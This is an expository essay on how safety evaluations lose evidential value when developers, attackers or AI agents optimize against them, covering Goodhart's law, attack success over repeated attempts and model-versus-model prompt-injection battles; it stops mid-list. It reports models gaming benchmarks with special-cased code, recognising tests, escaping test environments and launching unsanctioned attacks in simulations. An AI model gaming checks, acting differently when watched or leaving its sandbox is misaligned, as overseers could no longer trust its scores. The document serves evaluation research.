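# What a safety evaluation is for once AI agents can optimize directly against it

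## Safety evaluations and who optimizes against them

A safety evaluation tests an AI system and produces a score or verdict that people use as evidence about the harm the system could do or allow. AI companies run these evaluations before they release a model, government institutes run them to check on the companies, and researchers publish them as benchmarks, which are standard tests that anyone can apply to any model. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. Readers usually treat the results as measurements of a fixed object, which is reasonable if nobody has changed the object in response to the measurement, but doubtful once a person or a program can try something, look at the result and try again.

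### What an evaluation consists of

An evaluation starts with a system, which may be a language model alone or a model with its tools, filters and standing instructions. The system is given a set of test items. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, defines an item as an individual question or problem. A scorer then turns the system's behavior into a number or a label. The scorer can be a program that compares answers with a key, a second language model that grades by a written rubric, or a person. A threshold separates acceptable scores from unacceptable ones, and a decision follows. In *Safe AI Evaluation*, Lu (2026) uses "testing" only for producing the evidence and "evaluation" only for judging it against criteria.

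Capability tests measure what a system can do. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) puts models into a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones and counts how many of the 32 steps of a cyberattack each model completes. On average, models complete more steps when AISI lets them use more tokens, the fragments of text a model reads and writes. AISI notes that its simulated networks have no active defenders, so completing an attack there does not show that a model could do the same against a well-guarded company.

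Behavior tests look at what a system does when nobody has asked for the harmful act. In September 2026 AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, engaged in unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. (A supply-chain attack tampers with software on which other people rely.)

Safeguard tests measure whether a system's protections hold against someone who wants harmful output. Some use jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its set of cyber jailbreaks, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%.

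One example of a threshold is the level OpenAI calls "Critical" in cybersecurity. A model reaches it if, for instance, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI's preliminary tests of Astra did not establish that the model had reached this level, but the results were strong enough that the company could not rule it out. Under a cautious policy, being unable to rule it out is already a reason to act.

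All of these numbers depend on how the evaluation was set up. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) ran one automated attack against one small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, and varied only the conversation formatting, the filtering of special characters and the numerical precision. The attack success rate ranged from 71% to 85%. When they also removed the system message, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation, it fell to 47%.

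### Five uses of one score

NIST, the United States standards agency, acknowledges in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that automated benchmarks cannot meet every objective people have for an evaluation. A score that serves one objective well can be worthless for another.

The simplest use of a safety evaluation is to estimate a property of a model, such as the share of harmful requests it would answer. For the estimate to be accurate, the measured score (the result on the items used) must be close to the population score (the average over all the cases those items stand for). This requires enough items, and they must be representative of those cases. Safety datasets are often small. Beyer and colleagues calculate that if 75 of 150 attack prompts succeed, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 58%.

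Even a precise failure rate does not give the probability of harm, which also depends on how often the risky requests occur. Of the benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 79% rely mainly or wholly on pass/fail proportions, and 81% cover only risks that their makers had defined in advance. To get closer to risk, the reviewers multiply the share of requests that a model fails to refuse by the frequency of such requests in real conversations. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused similar shares of self-harm requests (97.8%) and hateful ones (95.1%), but by this estimate it fails to refuse roughly 1 self-harm request and 7 hateful requests per 100,000 queries.

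Certification, the decision to let a system operate, requires a score that differs between systems on either side of the risk threshold, but it doesn't require the exact rate of harm. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) expresses this as a likelihood ratio, which is the chance of the observed result if the system is too risky divided by its chance if the risk is acceptable. A ratio of 1 means the result favors neither possibility. Kaur gives the example of a benchmark of 520 prompts that draws no harmful output. When the possible harm rates are 1% and 0.5%, this result shifts the odds toward the lower rate almost fourteenfold. When they are 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio is 0.77, so the result is only weak evidence for the lower rate. A benchmark of this size can therefore support a decision about common harms but is far too small for rare catastrophic ones.

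Developers also use scores to guide training, or to choose one version of a model out of many. For these uses, the scores can be wrong in absolute terms as long as higher scores still correspond to safer systems, including the new systems that training produces. This condition is hard to meet. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, cites an experiment in which an evaluator and the skill it graded developed together. After the experimenters removed the evaluator's fixed anchors, almost everything passed one of its metrics. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes six rounds of attempts to repair a language model that served as the scorer in such a loop. Four rounds of rewriting the content of its rubric achieved nothing, and the only gain came from fixing the order in which the scorer had to produce its output. The paper concludes that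 a system under enough pressure will satisfy the scorer instead of the real objective whenever the scorer is learnable and easier to satisfy.

Safety evaluations can also refute a claim of safety. If a company says that its model cannot produce a certain output, one reproducible example disproves the claim, however long and unfairly the tester searched for it. The test cases don't need to be representative, but the scorer must rarely report a failure where there was none. In Kaur's model, a reproduced failure multiplies the odds that the system can produce the output by one over the false-positive rate, so a 1% rate gives a factor of 100. A clean result barely changes those odds.

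Evaluations can also estimate how much effort it takes to make a model depart from its intended behavior, as Beyer and colleagues want robustness datasets to do. By their count, GCG, an attack that needs access to the model's internals, takes 256,000 forward passes (single runs of the network) per prompt at its default settings. PAIR, which uses a second model to keep rewriting the request and needs only the target's replies, takes up to about 60,000. These figures are upper bounds on the effort required, since a cleverer attacker may find a method that takes less, so the estimate depends on how hard the tester looked for one.

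### Who does the optimizing

Optimizing against an evaluation means changing a system, an input or a behavior in response to the evaluation's results to get a preferred result. The optimizer is whoever or whatever does this, with or without intent to deceive.

| Optimizer | What it can change | What it usually sees |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model's weights, training data, filters and instructions; which version goes forward | Full scores and transcripts from its own tests, less from other people's |
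| Search agent | The candidate it is improving: a program, a prompt, a configuration | Whatever the testing software returns after each candidate |
| Outside attacker | The inputs to the system | Replies and refusals; the whole model, if its weights are public |
| Evaluated model | Its own behavior during the test | The task, its tools and surroundings, any errors it meets |

Much of what developers do to improve results on safety evaluations is good engineering. OpenAI describes testing Astra for jailbreaks, fixing the weaknesses it finds, and retrying jailbreaks from earlier rounds as regression tests. Passing those tests shows that the fixes held, but it is much weaker evidence that the model resists jailbreaks nobody has found yet. The same percentage can include both kinds of success. *AILuminate* (2025), a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, discourages techniques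 likely to raise test performance without a matching gain in safety, and it may exclude systems whose makers use them. That is the right distinction, but an outsider cannot tell from the score alone whether safety improved along with test performance.

A search agent is a model in a loop that proposes candidates, receives their scores and proposes better ones. The clearest experiment on such loops comes from outside safety. In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, Gallego (2026) had three leading language models rewrite kernels (small programs for graphics processors) and kept a new version only if it beat the current best on a few measured configurations. No prompt told the models to game the test. After each search, Gallego ran the winner on one configuration not used in the scoring. Of 53 gains, 16 did not carry over to this unseen configuration. In one of those 16 cases, Claude Opus 4.7 had written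 a special fast path for what it called "the benchmark case" in its notes. The program ran at 8.14 times the original speed on the measured configurations and at 0.90 times on the unseen one.

Gallego traced two of the sixteen failures to hardware already at its speed limit rather than to gaming, and the other 37 gains carried over. The experiment used one chip and mostly one search per model and task, so the 30% failure rate is a rough estimate. Gallego's finding that "selection pressure alone" produced the gaming is firmer.

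The model being evaluated can itself be the optimizer. Lu observes that when conventional software fails a test, a human developer changes it and runs the test again. An AI agent can change its own approach during a run by making a new plan, trying another tool, writing new code or delegating part of the work. Evaluators often set the goal and leave the method open, which favors any method that works, including leaving the test environment. OpenAI's agents did this in 2026 when they broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. A model may also recognize that it is being tested and adjust its behavior, an ability known as evaluation awareness.

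*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes two stages of optimizing against an evaluation. A weaker agent shifts its effort toward whatever a fixed evaluation covers. A stronger one produces work that is harder to assess, which reduces how much the evaluation covers. Adding checks might then never be enough, because the agent could degrade the evaluation faster than people improve it. The paper conjectures this but does not prove it.

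### Goodhart's law and its variants

The general problem is older than AI. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote, about British monetary policy, that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". Goodhart's law is now usually stated as a maxim that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) identifies at least four mechanisms behind it. In each, someone cares about a goal, *G*, and selects on a proxy, *M*.

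In the regressional variant, *M* is *G* plus noise, so selecting the highest *M* also selects for luck. Suppose a developer has twenty versions of a model, each of which would refuse 90% of harmful requests in the long run, and tests each one on its own random sample of 150 such requests. The best version will typically score 94 or 95%. Every inexact proxy has this effect, but it is fairly benign because in this simple model a higher *M* still predicts a higher *G* on average.

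The extremal variant occurs when selection pushes *M* to extreme values where its usual relation to *G* no longer holds. Models that refuse more may be safer across the ordinary range of refusal rates, but a model that refuses nearly everything will also refuse to tell someone how to recognize an overdose.

Causal Goodhart occurs when an action changes the metric *M* in a way that does not affect the goal *G*. If careful answers tend to carry warnings, a scorer may learn to reward warnings, and training will then add them to harmful answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) analyzes answer length the same way. Informative answers are both longer and better, so a scorer that has learned to favor length selects for length without quality.

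In the adversarial variant, another agent exploits the selection to pursue its own goal. For example, a model with aims its developer would reject could get released by behaving well whenever it believes it is being tested. The 2022 paper left this variant out of its analysis because the models in its experiments were too weak for adversarial strategies. That reason no longer holds. The failure modes Lu lists from recent incidents during evaluations include deception and uncontrolled coordination.

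*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the scheme's "adversarial" category is too broad to be of much use and that the regressional effect is hardly what the original law was about. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, warn that a gap between score and behavior is a symptom, and that identifying the variant requires evidence of the mechanism. For instance, Gallego's fast path looks like cheating, but a blind search with no aims would also have kept it. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A larger random sample reduces the role of luck in the developer's choice among twenty versions, but it does nothing about a model that can tell a test from real use.

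El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which pushing the measure too far is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that the difference depends on the tail of the distribution of the discrepancy between measure and goal. A long tail, where very large discrepancies are not so rare, favors Goodhart's law because hard selection on the measure can find those cases. This is a concern for safety work, where people most fear the rare, very large discrepancies.

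### Why a score needs its history

The case for reading scores differently can now be put as a short argument:

1. A score is evidence about a property only to the extent that whatever produced the score did not select for the score apart from the property.
2. AI agents make that kind of selection cheap.
3. So the evidential worth of a score depends on the selection behind it, and a reader needs to know both.

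The likelihood ratio supports the opening premise. Suppose that 95% of safe systems and 10% of unsafe ones pass a test. A pass then multiplies the odds that a system is safe by 9.5. If someone adjusts the unsafe systems so that 90% of them pass, without making them any safer, a pass multiplies the odds by only about 1.06, even though the test items, the scorer and the reported score are the same.

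Selecting for a score does not always invalidate it. Most of the gains in Gallego's searches were real. On one task, the models found speedups of 4.8 to 27 times even when the final check used a different kind of arithmetic. Selection does harm when the easiest way to raise the score does not improve the property the test is meant to measure, and how often that happens is an empirical question for each test.

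Gaming a test used to require someone who understood the test and had time to spare. Gallego's searches lasted 10 to 15 rounds each, and no person wrote any of the exploits.

Selection hurts some uses of a score more than others. If a system was heavily selected for passing, a pass is weaker evidence of safety, but a failure is still valid evidence and, if anything, stronger. An attacker's search distorts an estimate of how often ordinary users will encounter harm, but it is what the evaluator wants to measure when estimating how much effort it takes to cause a failure. A strong search by the tester can even make a pass more informative. Kaur calculates that if an attack campaign would break 90% of unsafe systems but only 10% of safe ones, surviving it once is as informative as a clean result on roughly 4,400 ordinary benchmark prompts at a harm rate of 0.1%. If a campaign breaks safe and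 unsafe systems equally often, surviving it provides no evidence about whether a system is safe.

Many evaluations, however, run only once. A university group writes some items, tests a finished model on them and publishes the result. Nobody optimized for that score, so the argument would seem not to apply, and only the usual questions about sample size and coverage would seem worth asking.

That is correct under four conditions, which are stricter than "run once". The model's builders must not have trained on the items or on close copies of them. The evaluators must have settled their prompts and settings on other data. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests reserving 20 to 30% of the items for the final run, and counts failure to keep the data apart among the most common and consequential mistakes. Nobody may have picked this model or this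 result because of how it scored. The model must have no means of working toward the score during the run, which is mostly true of a model taking a short multiple-choice quiz but not of an agent with tools and hours to spend.

Gallego's final check shows how a one-time test can fail to qualify for the exemption. It ran after the search and sent no feedback to the models, but three of the task descriptions happened to disclose the configuration it would use. On each of those tasks, at least one model wrote code specifically for that configuration and passed. When Gallego removed the disclosure and repeated the searches, the models no longer wrote code for those configurations, and on one task the winner's result on the final check fell from 2.31 times the original speed to 0.68 times. A one-time test also tends to lose the exemption once its items and score are published, because developers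 can then train the next model toward them.

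## An evaluation as a game with an iteration budget

When someone can respond to the results of a safety evaluation, the evaluation becomes a game in the sense of game theory, where each player chooses moves and the outcome for each depends on what the other does. The players are the evaluator and the optimizer. The system and the scorer only react to the players' moves, unless the tested model is itself the optimizer.

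### Players, moves and payoffs

The game usually runs as follows:

1. The evaluator chooses the test items, the scorer, the threshold, the number of attempts and what the optimizer will learn from each one.
2. The optimizer makes an attempt, such as a new version of the model or a new input to it.
3. The system runs, the scorer labels the result, and some of this information goes back to the optimizer.
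4. The optimizer chooses its next attempt in light of everything it has learned so far, and steps 2 and 3 repeat until the stopping rule ends the game.
5. The evaluator looks at the result and reaches a verdict.

A static evaluation assumes a game with a single attempt, which no earlier result has influenced.

The evaluator is at a disadvantage when it moves first, because the optimizer can fit its attempts to the test. The evaluator can reduce this disadvantage by delaying some of its choices, for instance by drawing the test items only after the developer has handed over the final model. Inspection games, in which one side decides whether to comply without knowing whether the other will check, rely on the same idea.

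Neither player sees everything. The optimizer often doesn't know the items or the scorer's rules and has to infer them from the feedback. The evaluator often sees only the attempt the optimizer submits, not the ones it made in private on a copy of the test or on a similar model.

An outside attacker gains *V* from a success and uses resources worth *c* on each attempt, so another attempt is worthwhile as long as its chance of success times *V* exceeds *c*. A developer gains from a passing score and uses resources on each new version. The evaluator loses by clearing a dangerous system or blocking a safe one, and also uses resources on testing. These interests don't always conflict. A red team, a group that attacks a system on the evaluator's behalf, plays the attacker's part, and the evaluator wants it to succeed if success is possible, because a lazy red team makes a weak system look strong.

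An attacker normally stops at the first success or when the attempts run out, and a developer stops when the score clears the threshold. Both keep the attempt that best suits their goal, and the reported result leaves out the others unless somebody records them.

### Noise, contamination and strategic classification

Language models are partly random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal on one run and a harmful answer on the next. Averaging over more runs gives an evaluator a more accurate result, but an optimizer that keeps only its best run gets a less representative result the more runs it makes.

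*AgentSecBench* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) uses paired controls to distinguish an attack's effect from chance. Each document that carries an attack has a matching harmless document. The paper measures how often the model produces the forbidden output on each, then subtracts the harmless document's rate from the attack document's rate.

The scorer's mistakes matter more as attempts accumulate, because one false positive is enough to record a success. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) describes a test in which the experimenters repeatedly sent identical harmful requests. A scorer that only looked for refusal phrases gave a success rate of 100%, compared with 50% when a language model graded the answers and 42% in an informal manual review. Half of the apparent successes were thus the first scorer's errors, but the rest indicate that a model that refuses a request once may comply the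 next time.

Contamination, the accidental presence of test items in a model's training data, also raises scores. Because nobody is reacting to the results, the effect does not grow with repeated runs of the test. Fresh items remove the effect of contamination, but in the game they help only until the optimizer has had time to optimize against them.

Strategic classification, which Moritz Hardt and colleagues introduced in 2016, is a closer analogy. An institution announces a rule, for example for granting loans, and people change their circumstances to satisfy it when they would gain more than they lose. Since they know the rule, they can work out their best response in one step. An optimizer facing a hidden test has to find one by trial and error, so the number of attempts matters. If the evaluator publishes the items and the scorer, the game comes close to strategic classification, because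 the optimizer can run its own trials without submitting them to the evaluator.

### What the budget consists of

The iteration budget is the number of attempts the optimizer gets, together with the feedback, memory, compute and money available for them. Two budgets with the same number of attempts can be very different.

An attempt may be one message, a whole conversation or a complete training run. It also matters whether the count applies to each test case or to the whole test. Fifteen attempts on each of 100 cases make 1,500 attempts, and an attacker may be free to concentrate them on the most promising cases.

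Feedback ranges from a single pass/fail bit to full transcripts with the scorer's comments. The amount of feedback also limits how far an optimizer can inflate its score on a hidden test set. Without any feedback, even a large number of attempts may achieve little. AI4I (2026), an Italian research institute, used fixed disguises for harmful requests in about 50,000 attempts against each of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. At most 0.2% succeeded. Almost all the confirmed successes in its tests came from attacks that rewrote the request after each refusal.

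The optimizer needs memory to use the feedback later. The defending system may have a memory too, which can help it notice a persistent attacker but can also become a target. An attacker may plant something in an agent's stored notes that changes its behavior weeks later. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reviewed 116 papers and found no benchmark that tests for attacks that build up across sessions in this way.

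In practice, compute and money limit how many attempts an attacker can make. If each attempt costs *c* and succeeds independently with probability *p*, the attacker needs 1/*p* attempts on average, so a success costs *c*/*p* on average. At a 1% success rate and ten cents per attempt, that is ten dollars.

### Success within *k* attempts

Suppose that an attack on one test case succeeds with probability *p* and that attempts are independent. Each attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so all *k* fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

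1 − (1 − p)^k

The same formula applies to a developer who retries until a model passes a test. An unsafe model that passes a freshly drawn test 10% of the time will pass at least one of 15 such tests 79% of the time.

The formula holds for a single case, but a test covers many cases, which may differ in vulnerability. The table compares two imaginary systems. In one, every case has a 1% chance of failing per attempt. In the other, a tenth of the cases have a 10% chance and the rest cannot fail.

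| Attempts per case | Every case at 1% | A tenth of cases at 10%, the rest at zero |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 15 | 14% | 7.9% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |

A test with one attempt per case cannot distinguish these systems, because their first-attempt success rates are the same. With more attempts, the rate keeps climbing toward 100% on the uniform system but levels off at 10% on the mixed one.

If the attacker learns nothing between attempts, the first-attempt success rate *p* limits the success rate within *k* attempts. That rate can't be lower than *p* or higher than 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, which is the rate when every case is equally vulnerable, because any variation between cases lowers the average. With a first-attempt rate of 1%, the rate within 15 attempts must be between 1% and 14%. An attacker who learns between attempts can exceed the upper limit.

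How the attacker distributes the attempts also matters. On the mixed system, 100 attempts at one randomly chosen case succeed 10% of the time, while one attempt at each of 100 randomly chosen cases produces at least one success 63% of the time. An attacker who needs a particular harmful output is limited to the first approach, but one who would be satisfied with any harmful output can use the second. After 15 failures on the same case, the chance that the next attempt will work has dropped from 1% to about 0.2%, because the case is probably one of those that cannot fail, so a sensible attacker would switch to another case.

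### Fifteen rounds between language models

In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) had language models play this game against each other. In each of the 21 scenarios, a defender model has a job, such as drafting replies to support tickets, and the attacker controls part of the text that the defender reads. A program checks the defender's output for a specific violation, for example revealing an earlier user's password. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both roles. Each of the nine pairings played five battles per scenario, for a total of 945.

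A battle lasted up to 15 rounds and ended at the attacker's first success. The attacker saw its earlier attempts, the defender's replies and the scorer's feedback. The defender started each round with no memory of earlier ones, as a chatbot does when someone keeps opening new sessions. The table gives the share of battles that attackers had won by each round.

| By round | Opus 4.6 defending | GPT-5.4 defending | Gemini 2.5 Pro defending | All |
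|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% | 3.7% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% | 5.1% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% | 9.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% | 11.4% |

In a one-round test, these models would have looked almost invulnerable. By round 15 the attackers had won 108 battles, 23 of them in the last five rounds, so the total was still rising when the budget ran out.

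The timing of the wins suggests that the attackers were learning. If their chance of winning each battle had stayed the same from round to round, they would on average have won at least as many battles in the first round as in any later one, because the easiest battles would end first. They won 3 battles in the first round and 32 in the next two combined.

A separate experiment on three of the scenarios confirms that memory helps attackers. Attackers that could see their previous attempts and the replies won 13 of 36 battles, while those that also had 15 attempts but couldn't see this history won none of 36. The benefit depended on how well the attacker could work out what to change after a failure. With the history, Opus won 11 of its 18 battles and GPT-5.4 won only 2 of 18.

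Part of the gap between one round and 15 comes from the choice of scenarios, which Jain and colleagues revised during development partly so that successful attacks could emerge over several rounds. The gap may therefore differ in size on other tasks. This objection applies less to the history experiment, because both groups of attackers faced the same scenarios.

Giving the defender memory had the opposite effect. Opus's attack success across three scenarios fell from 57.4% (31 of 54 battles) to 31.5% (17 of 54) when the defender could remember earlier rounds. Almost all of the drop came from one scenario, in which the defender extracts tasks from a meeting transcript. The attacker's wins there fell from 13 of 18 to 1 of 18, while in the password scenario they fell only from 13 to 11.

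When Jain and colleagues also adapted the attacker's instructions to a defender with memory, the attacker's success rate fell further, from 31.5% to 14.8%. It fell because the new instructions were worse, not because the defense was stronger. Against a defender without memory, the attacker won 2 of 54 battles with the new instructions, compared with 31 with the original ones. A real attacker could keep using the original instructions, so 31.5% is the better estimate of how vulnerable a defender with memory is.

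The evaluator can also change the defender's instructions. Adding one paragraph that told the defender to distrust later additions that contradict the main text cut the attackers' wins across six scenarios from 110 of 270 battles to 70 of 270. It eliminated their wins in two scenarios that relied on faked authority, but in the password scenario their wins stayed at 18 of 45.

The headline figure overstates the benefit of using several attackers. Against each defender, the three attackers together found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as the best one alone, but they also fought three times as many battles. Every win used a different input, so the number of distinct successful inputs is the same as the number of wins. The three attackers together won 25 battles against Opus, while the best attacker, at its observed rate, would have won about 45 if it had fought all the battles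 itself.

Pooling the three attackers widened the coverage, mainly against Gemini, where together they broke 12 scenarios and no single attacker broke more than 9. In one scenario, where the defender plays a merchant in a game, Opus won none of its 15 battles as an attacker, while GPT-5.4 won 8 of its 10 battles against GPT-5.4 and Gemini. But Opus could exploit this weakness too. In the experiment with the added paragraph, it won 10 of 15 battles against Gemini in the same scenario when the defender had its original instructions. Some of the wider coverage may therefore come from the extra battles and not from the variety of attackers. Several attackers are still useful to an evaluator who can run only a few battles per scenario, since one attacker may miss a weakness that another finds immediately.

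Attackers can also reuse successful attacks. Jain and colleagues took the sequences of inputs from 62 successful battles and replayed each one three times against every defender. The replays succeeded in 67% of trials on the original target and in 12% on the other models. Attacks transferred unevenly between models. Those that had beaten GPT-5.4 worked on Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, while those that had beaten Gemini worked on GPT-5.4 in 6 of 114. An attacker with a large iteration budget can therefore find attacks that many later attackers can reuse with almost no iteration of their own.

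The 945 battles took 13,189 rounds and, by the researchers' estimate, about 110 million tokens, or roughly a million tokens per win. The average battle lasted under seven minutes. The researchers did not record how much they were charged.

These percentages are imprecise because most combinations of attacker, defender and scenario had only five battles. The defenders also had no real tools to misuse. A broader check for forbidden output, which also counts secrets quoted inside refusals, raises the total from 108 wins to 152. Six of the 21 scenarios produced no wins under the main check, while the one about support tickets produced 30 of the 108.

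### Other measurements of repeated attempts

Most published figures concern agent hijacking, also called indirect prompt injection. The attacker hides instructions in material an agent will read, such as an email or a web page, and hopes the agent will follow them. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tested agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports that a single attempt succeeded 57% of the time on average across five malicious tasks, and that the average rose to 80% with 25 attempts at each attack.

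Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives figures for newer models at one and 15 attempts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, a later model, describes it as the company's most robust so far on the same benchmark. VentureBeat reports a longer series, in which Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 with up to 200 attempts while the model operated a graphical interface.

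The last column below shows what the formula would give if every case were as vulnerable as the average case and attackers learned nothing.

| Target | One attempt | Within *k* attempts | Formula | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57% | 80% (*k* = 25) | over 99.9% | CAISI |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no added safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% (*k* = 200) | over 99.9% | VentureBeat |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% (*k* = 15) | 37.6% | Schneier on Security |
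| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% (*k* = 15) | 7.2% | Schneier on Security |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% (*k* = 15) | 3.0% | Schneier on Security |
| Three defenders together | 0.3% | 11.4% (*k* = 15) | 4.7% | Jain and colleagues |

In the first five rows, repetition raised the success rate considerably, but by less than the formula gives. One would expect this if cases differ in vulnerability and some attacks fail however often they are repeated. In the last row, the result is more than twice the formula's figure. Three first-round wins are too few to prove by themselves that the attackers exceeded the limit for attackers who don't learn, because the true first-round rate could be as high as 0.9%, which would raise that limit to 13%. But the burst of wins in rounds two and three and the experiment with history also suggest that they did.

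Changing the attack can raise the success rate more than repeating it. On a different set of tasks, CAISI and the British AISI developed new attacks for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which raised the success rate from 11% with the best existing attack to 81%. The setting also matters. VentureBeat reports that in a constrained coding environment, all 200 attacks on Opus 4.6 failed. In the graphical interface, the success rate after 200 attempts was 78.6% with safeguards off and 57.1% with them on.

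More rounds do not always help an attacker who learns. In the AI4I tests, successful attacks usually worked within the first one or two rewrites, and further rewrites added little. In Jain and colleagues' tests, about a fifth of all wins came after round ten. The two studies don't contradict each other, because they used different attackers, targets and tasks, but a tester who had seen only one would choose the wrong iteration budget for the other's setup.

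CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a public contest at the far end of the scale, in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 hijacking attempts against 13 leading models and broke every model at least once. That finding is weak on its own because there were around 19,000 attempts per model, and even an attack that works once in 10,000 tries would probably succeed at least once in that many. The differences between models in the number of successes are more informative. Attacks that beat the more robust models were also likely to work on the less robust ones, but the reverse did not hold.

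The size of the budget can decide which attack looks stronger. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini, one that randomly changes the spelling of a request and one that uses a trained attack model. The random changes did worse on the first attempt but better by the fifteenth. After 1,000 attempts, they had succeeded on 93% of requests, against 75% for the trained model. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* reports a similar reversal from changing the number and arrangement of attempts. In the battles between language models, Opus had lost more often than GPT-5.4 by round 10 and less often by round 15, although that difference is small enough to be chance.

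### Extrapolating the curve

Testing thousands of attempts on every case is expensive, so researchers try to predict the rest of the curve from its beginning. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain why the curve for many requests often has a different shape from the curve for one. On any single request, the chance that all *k* attempts fail shrinks exponentially, as the formula says. Averaged over many requests, the share that remains unbroken often shrinks much more slowly, following a power law proportional to k^(−b) for some constant *b*. If *b* is 0.5, halving the unbroken share takes four times as many attempts, and if *b* is 0.25, sixteen times as many.

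The power law arises because requests differ in difficulty. Easy requests succeed within a few attempts, and after that the average depends on requests with a tiny chance of success per attempt. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the power law appears exactly when the distribution of these chances itself follows a power law near zero. They also explain why, in earlier experiments, success against Llama 3 8B, a small open model, rose faster than any power law. Every request in that test succeeded within the budget, so no group of very hard ones was left.

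If the tester extrapolates by estimating *p* separately for each request and putting it into the formula, they will underestimate the risk from requests that never succeeded in the trial. A request with a true success chance of 0.5% per attempt has a 61% chance of never succeeding in 100 attempts. The tester would then estimate its risk as zero for any number of attempts, even though it has a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000.

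Feng and colleagues measured the size of this error on 159 harmful requests, with three attacks, two target models and two scorers. They used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate at 1,000. The obvious method was off by 12 percentage points on average, and its misses were underestimates. Their own method first fits a curve to the spread of vulnerability across requests, which allows for small chances that the trial was too short to reveal. Its average error was 1.7 points. In the simplest version, if U(n) is the share of requests still unbroken after *n* attempts, then

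U(N) ≈ U(n) × (n/N)^a

where the fitted number *a* is small when many requests are very hard to break. With 20% unbroken after 100 attempts and *a* equal to 0.3, about 10% would remain after 1,000.

Other ways of fitting the curve do worse. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) compares several methods on data with 10,000 attempts per problem. Fitting straight lines to the early results on logarithmic scales often predicted success rates above 100%, and an earlier method, which fits a distribution, consistently gave estimates that were too low for large numbers of attempts. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes the power law itself and finds that its exponent drifts as attempts accumulate, so a constant exponent fitted to a short trial gives misleading predictions for a long one.

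Feng and colleagues point out that even a good fit applies only to the combination of requests, attacker, model and scorer that produced it. Their method also assumes that attempts are independent. That assumption fails when an attacker adapts to each refusal, a defender remembers earlier rounds, or a company blocks the account after the tenth try. A constant fitted to independent attempts therefore doesn't describe the battles in which history made the difference between 0 and 13 wins out of 36. To learn an adaptive attacker's success rate at round 50, a tester has to let it play 50 rounds.

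## How far repeated feedback can inflate a held-out score

Developers often keep some test items away from the process that builds and tunes a model. The first time they use this held-out set, the model does not depend on which items the evaluators drew, so its score differs from the population score only by sampling error, which shrinks as the number of items grows. If the developers then change the model in response to the score and test it again on the same items, the new model depends on those items, even if nobody on the team has seen any of them.

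Adaptive data analysis is the study of this situation, in which each question about a data set depends on the answers to earlier ones. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) compares how much data analysts need with and without such dependence. If they fix all their questions in advance, the number of items they need grows with the logarithm of the number of questions, so going from 10 questions to 1,000 triples it. If their questions depend on earlier answers and the tester replies with exact averages, the number of items may have to grow in proportion to the number of questions, so the same change could require a hundred times as many. Textbooks advise using new items in every round, but that would split 1,000 items over 20 rounds into sets of only 50.

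### A high score from random guesses

A simple attack from Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, shows how little the optimizer has to know. Suppose a filter must label 1,000 requests as harmful or harmless, and the tester reports only the share of correct labels. The optimizer proceeds as follows:

1. It submits 200 lists of random labels.
2. It keeps the lists that scored above 50%, which will be about half of them.
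3. For each request, it takes the majority label among the lists it kept, and submits the result.

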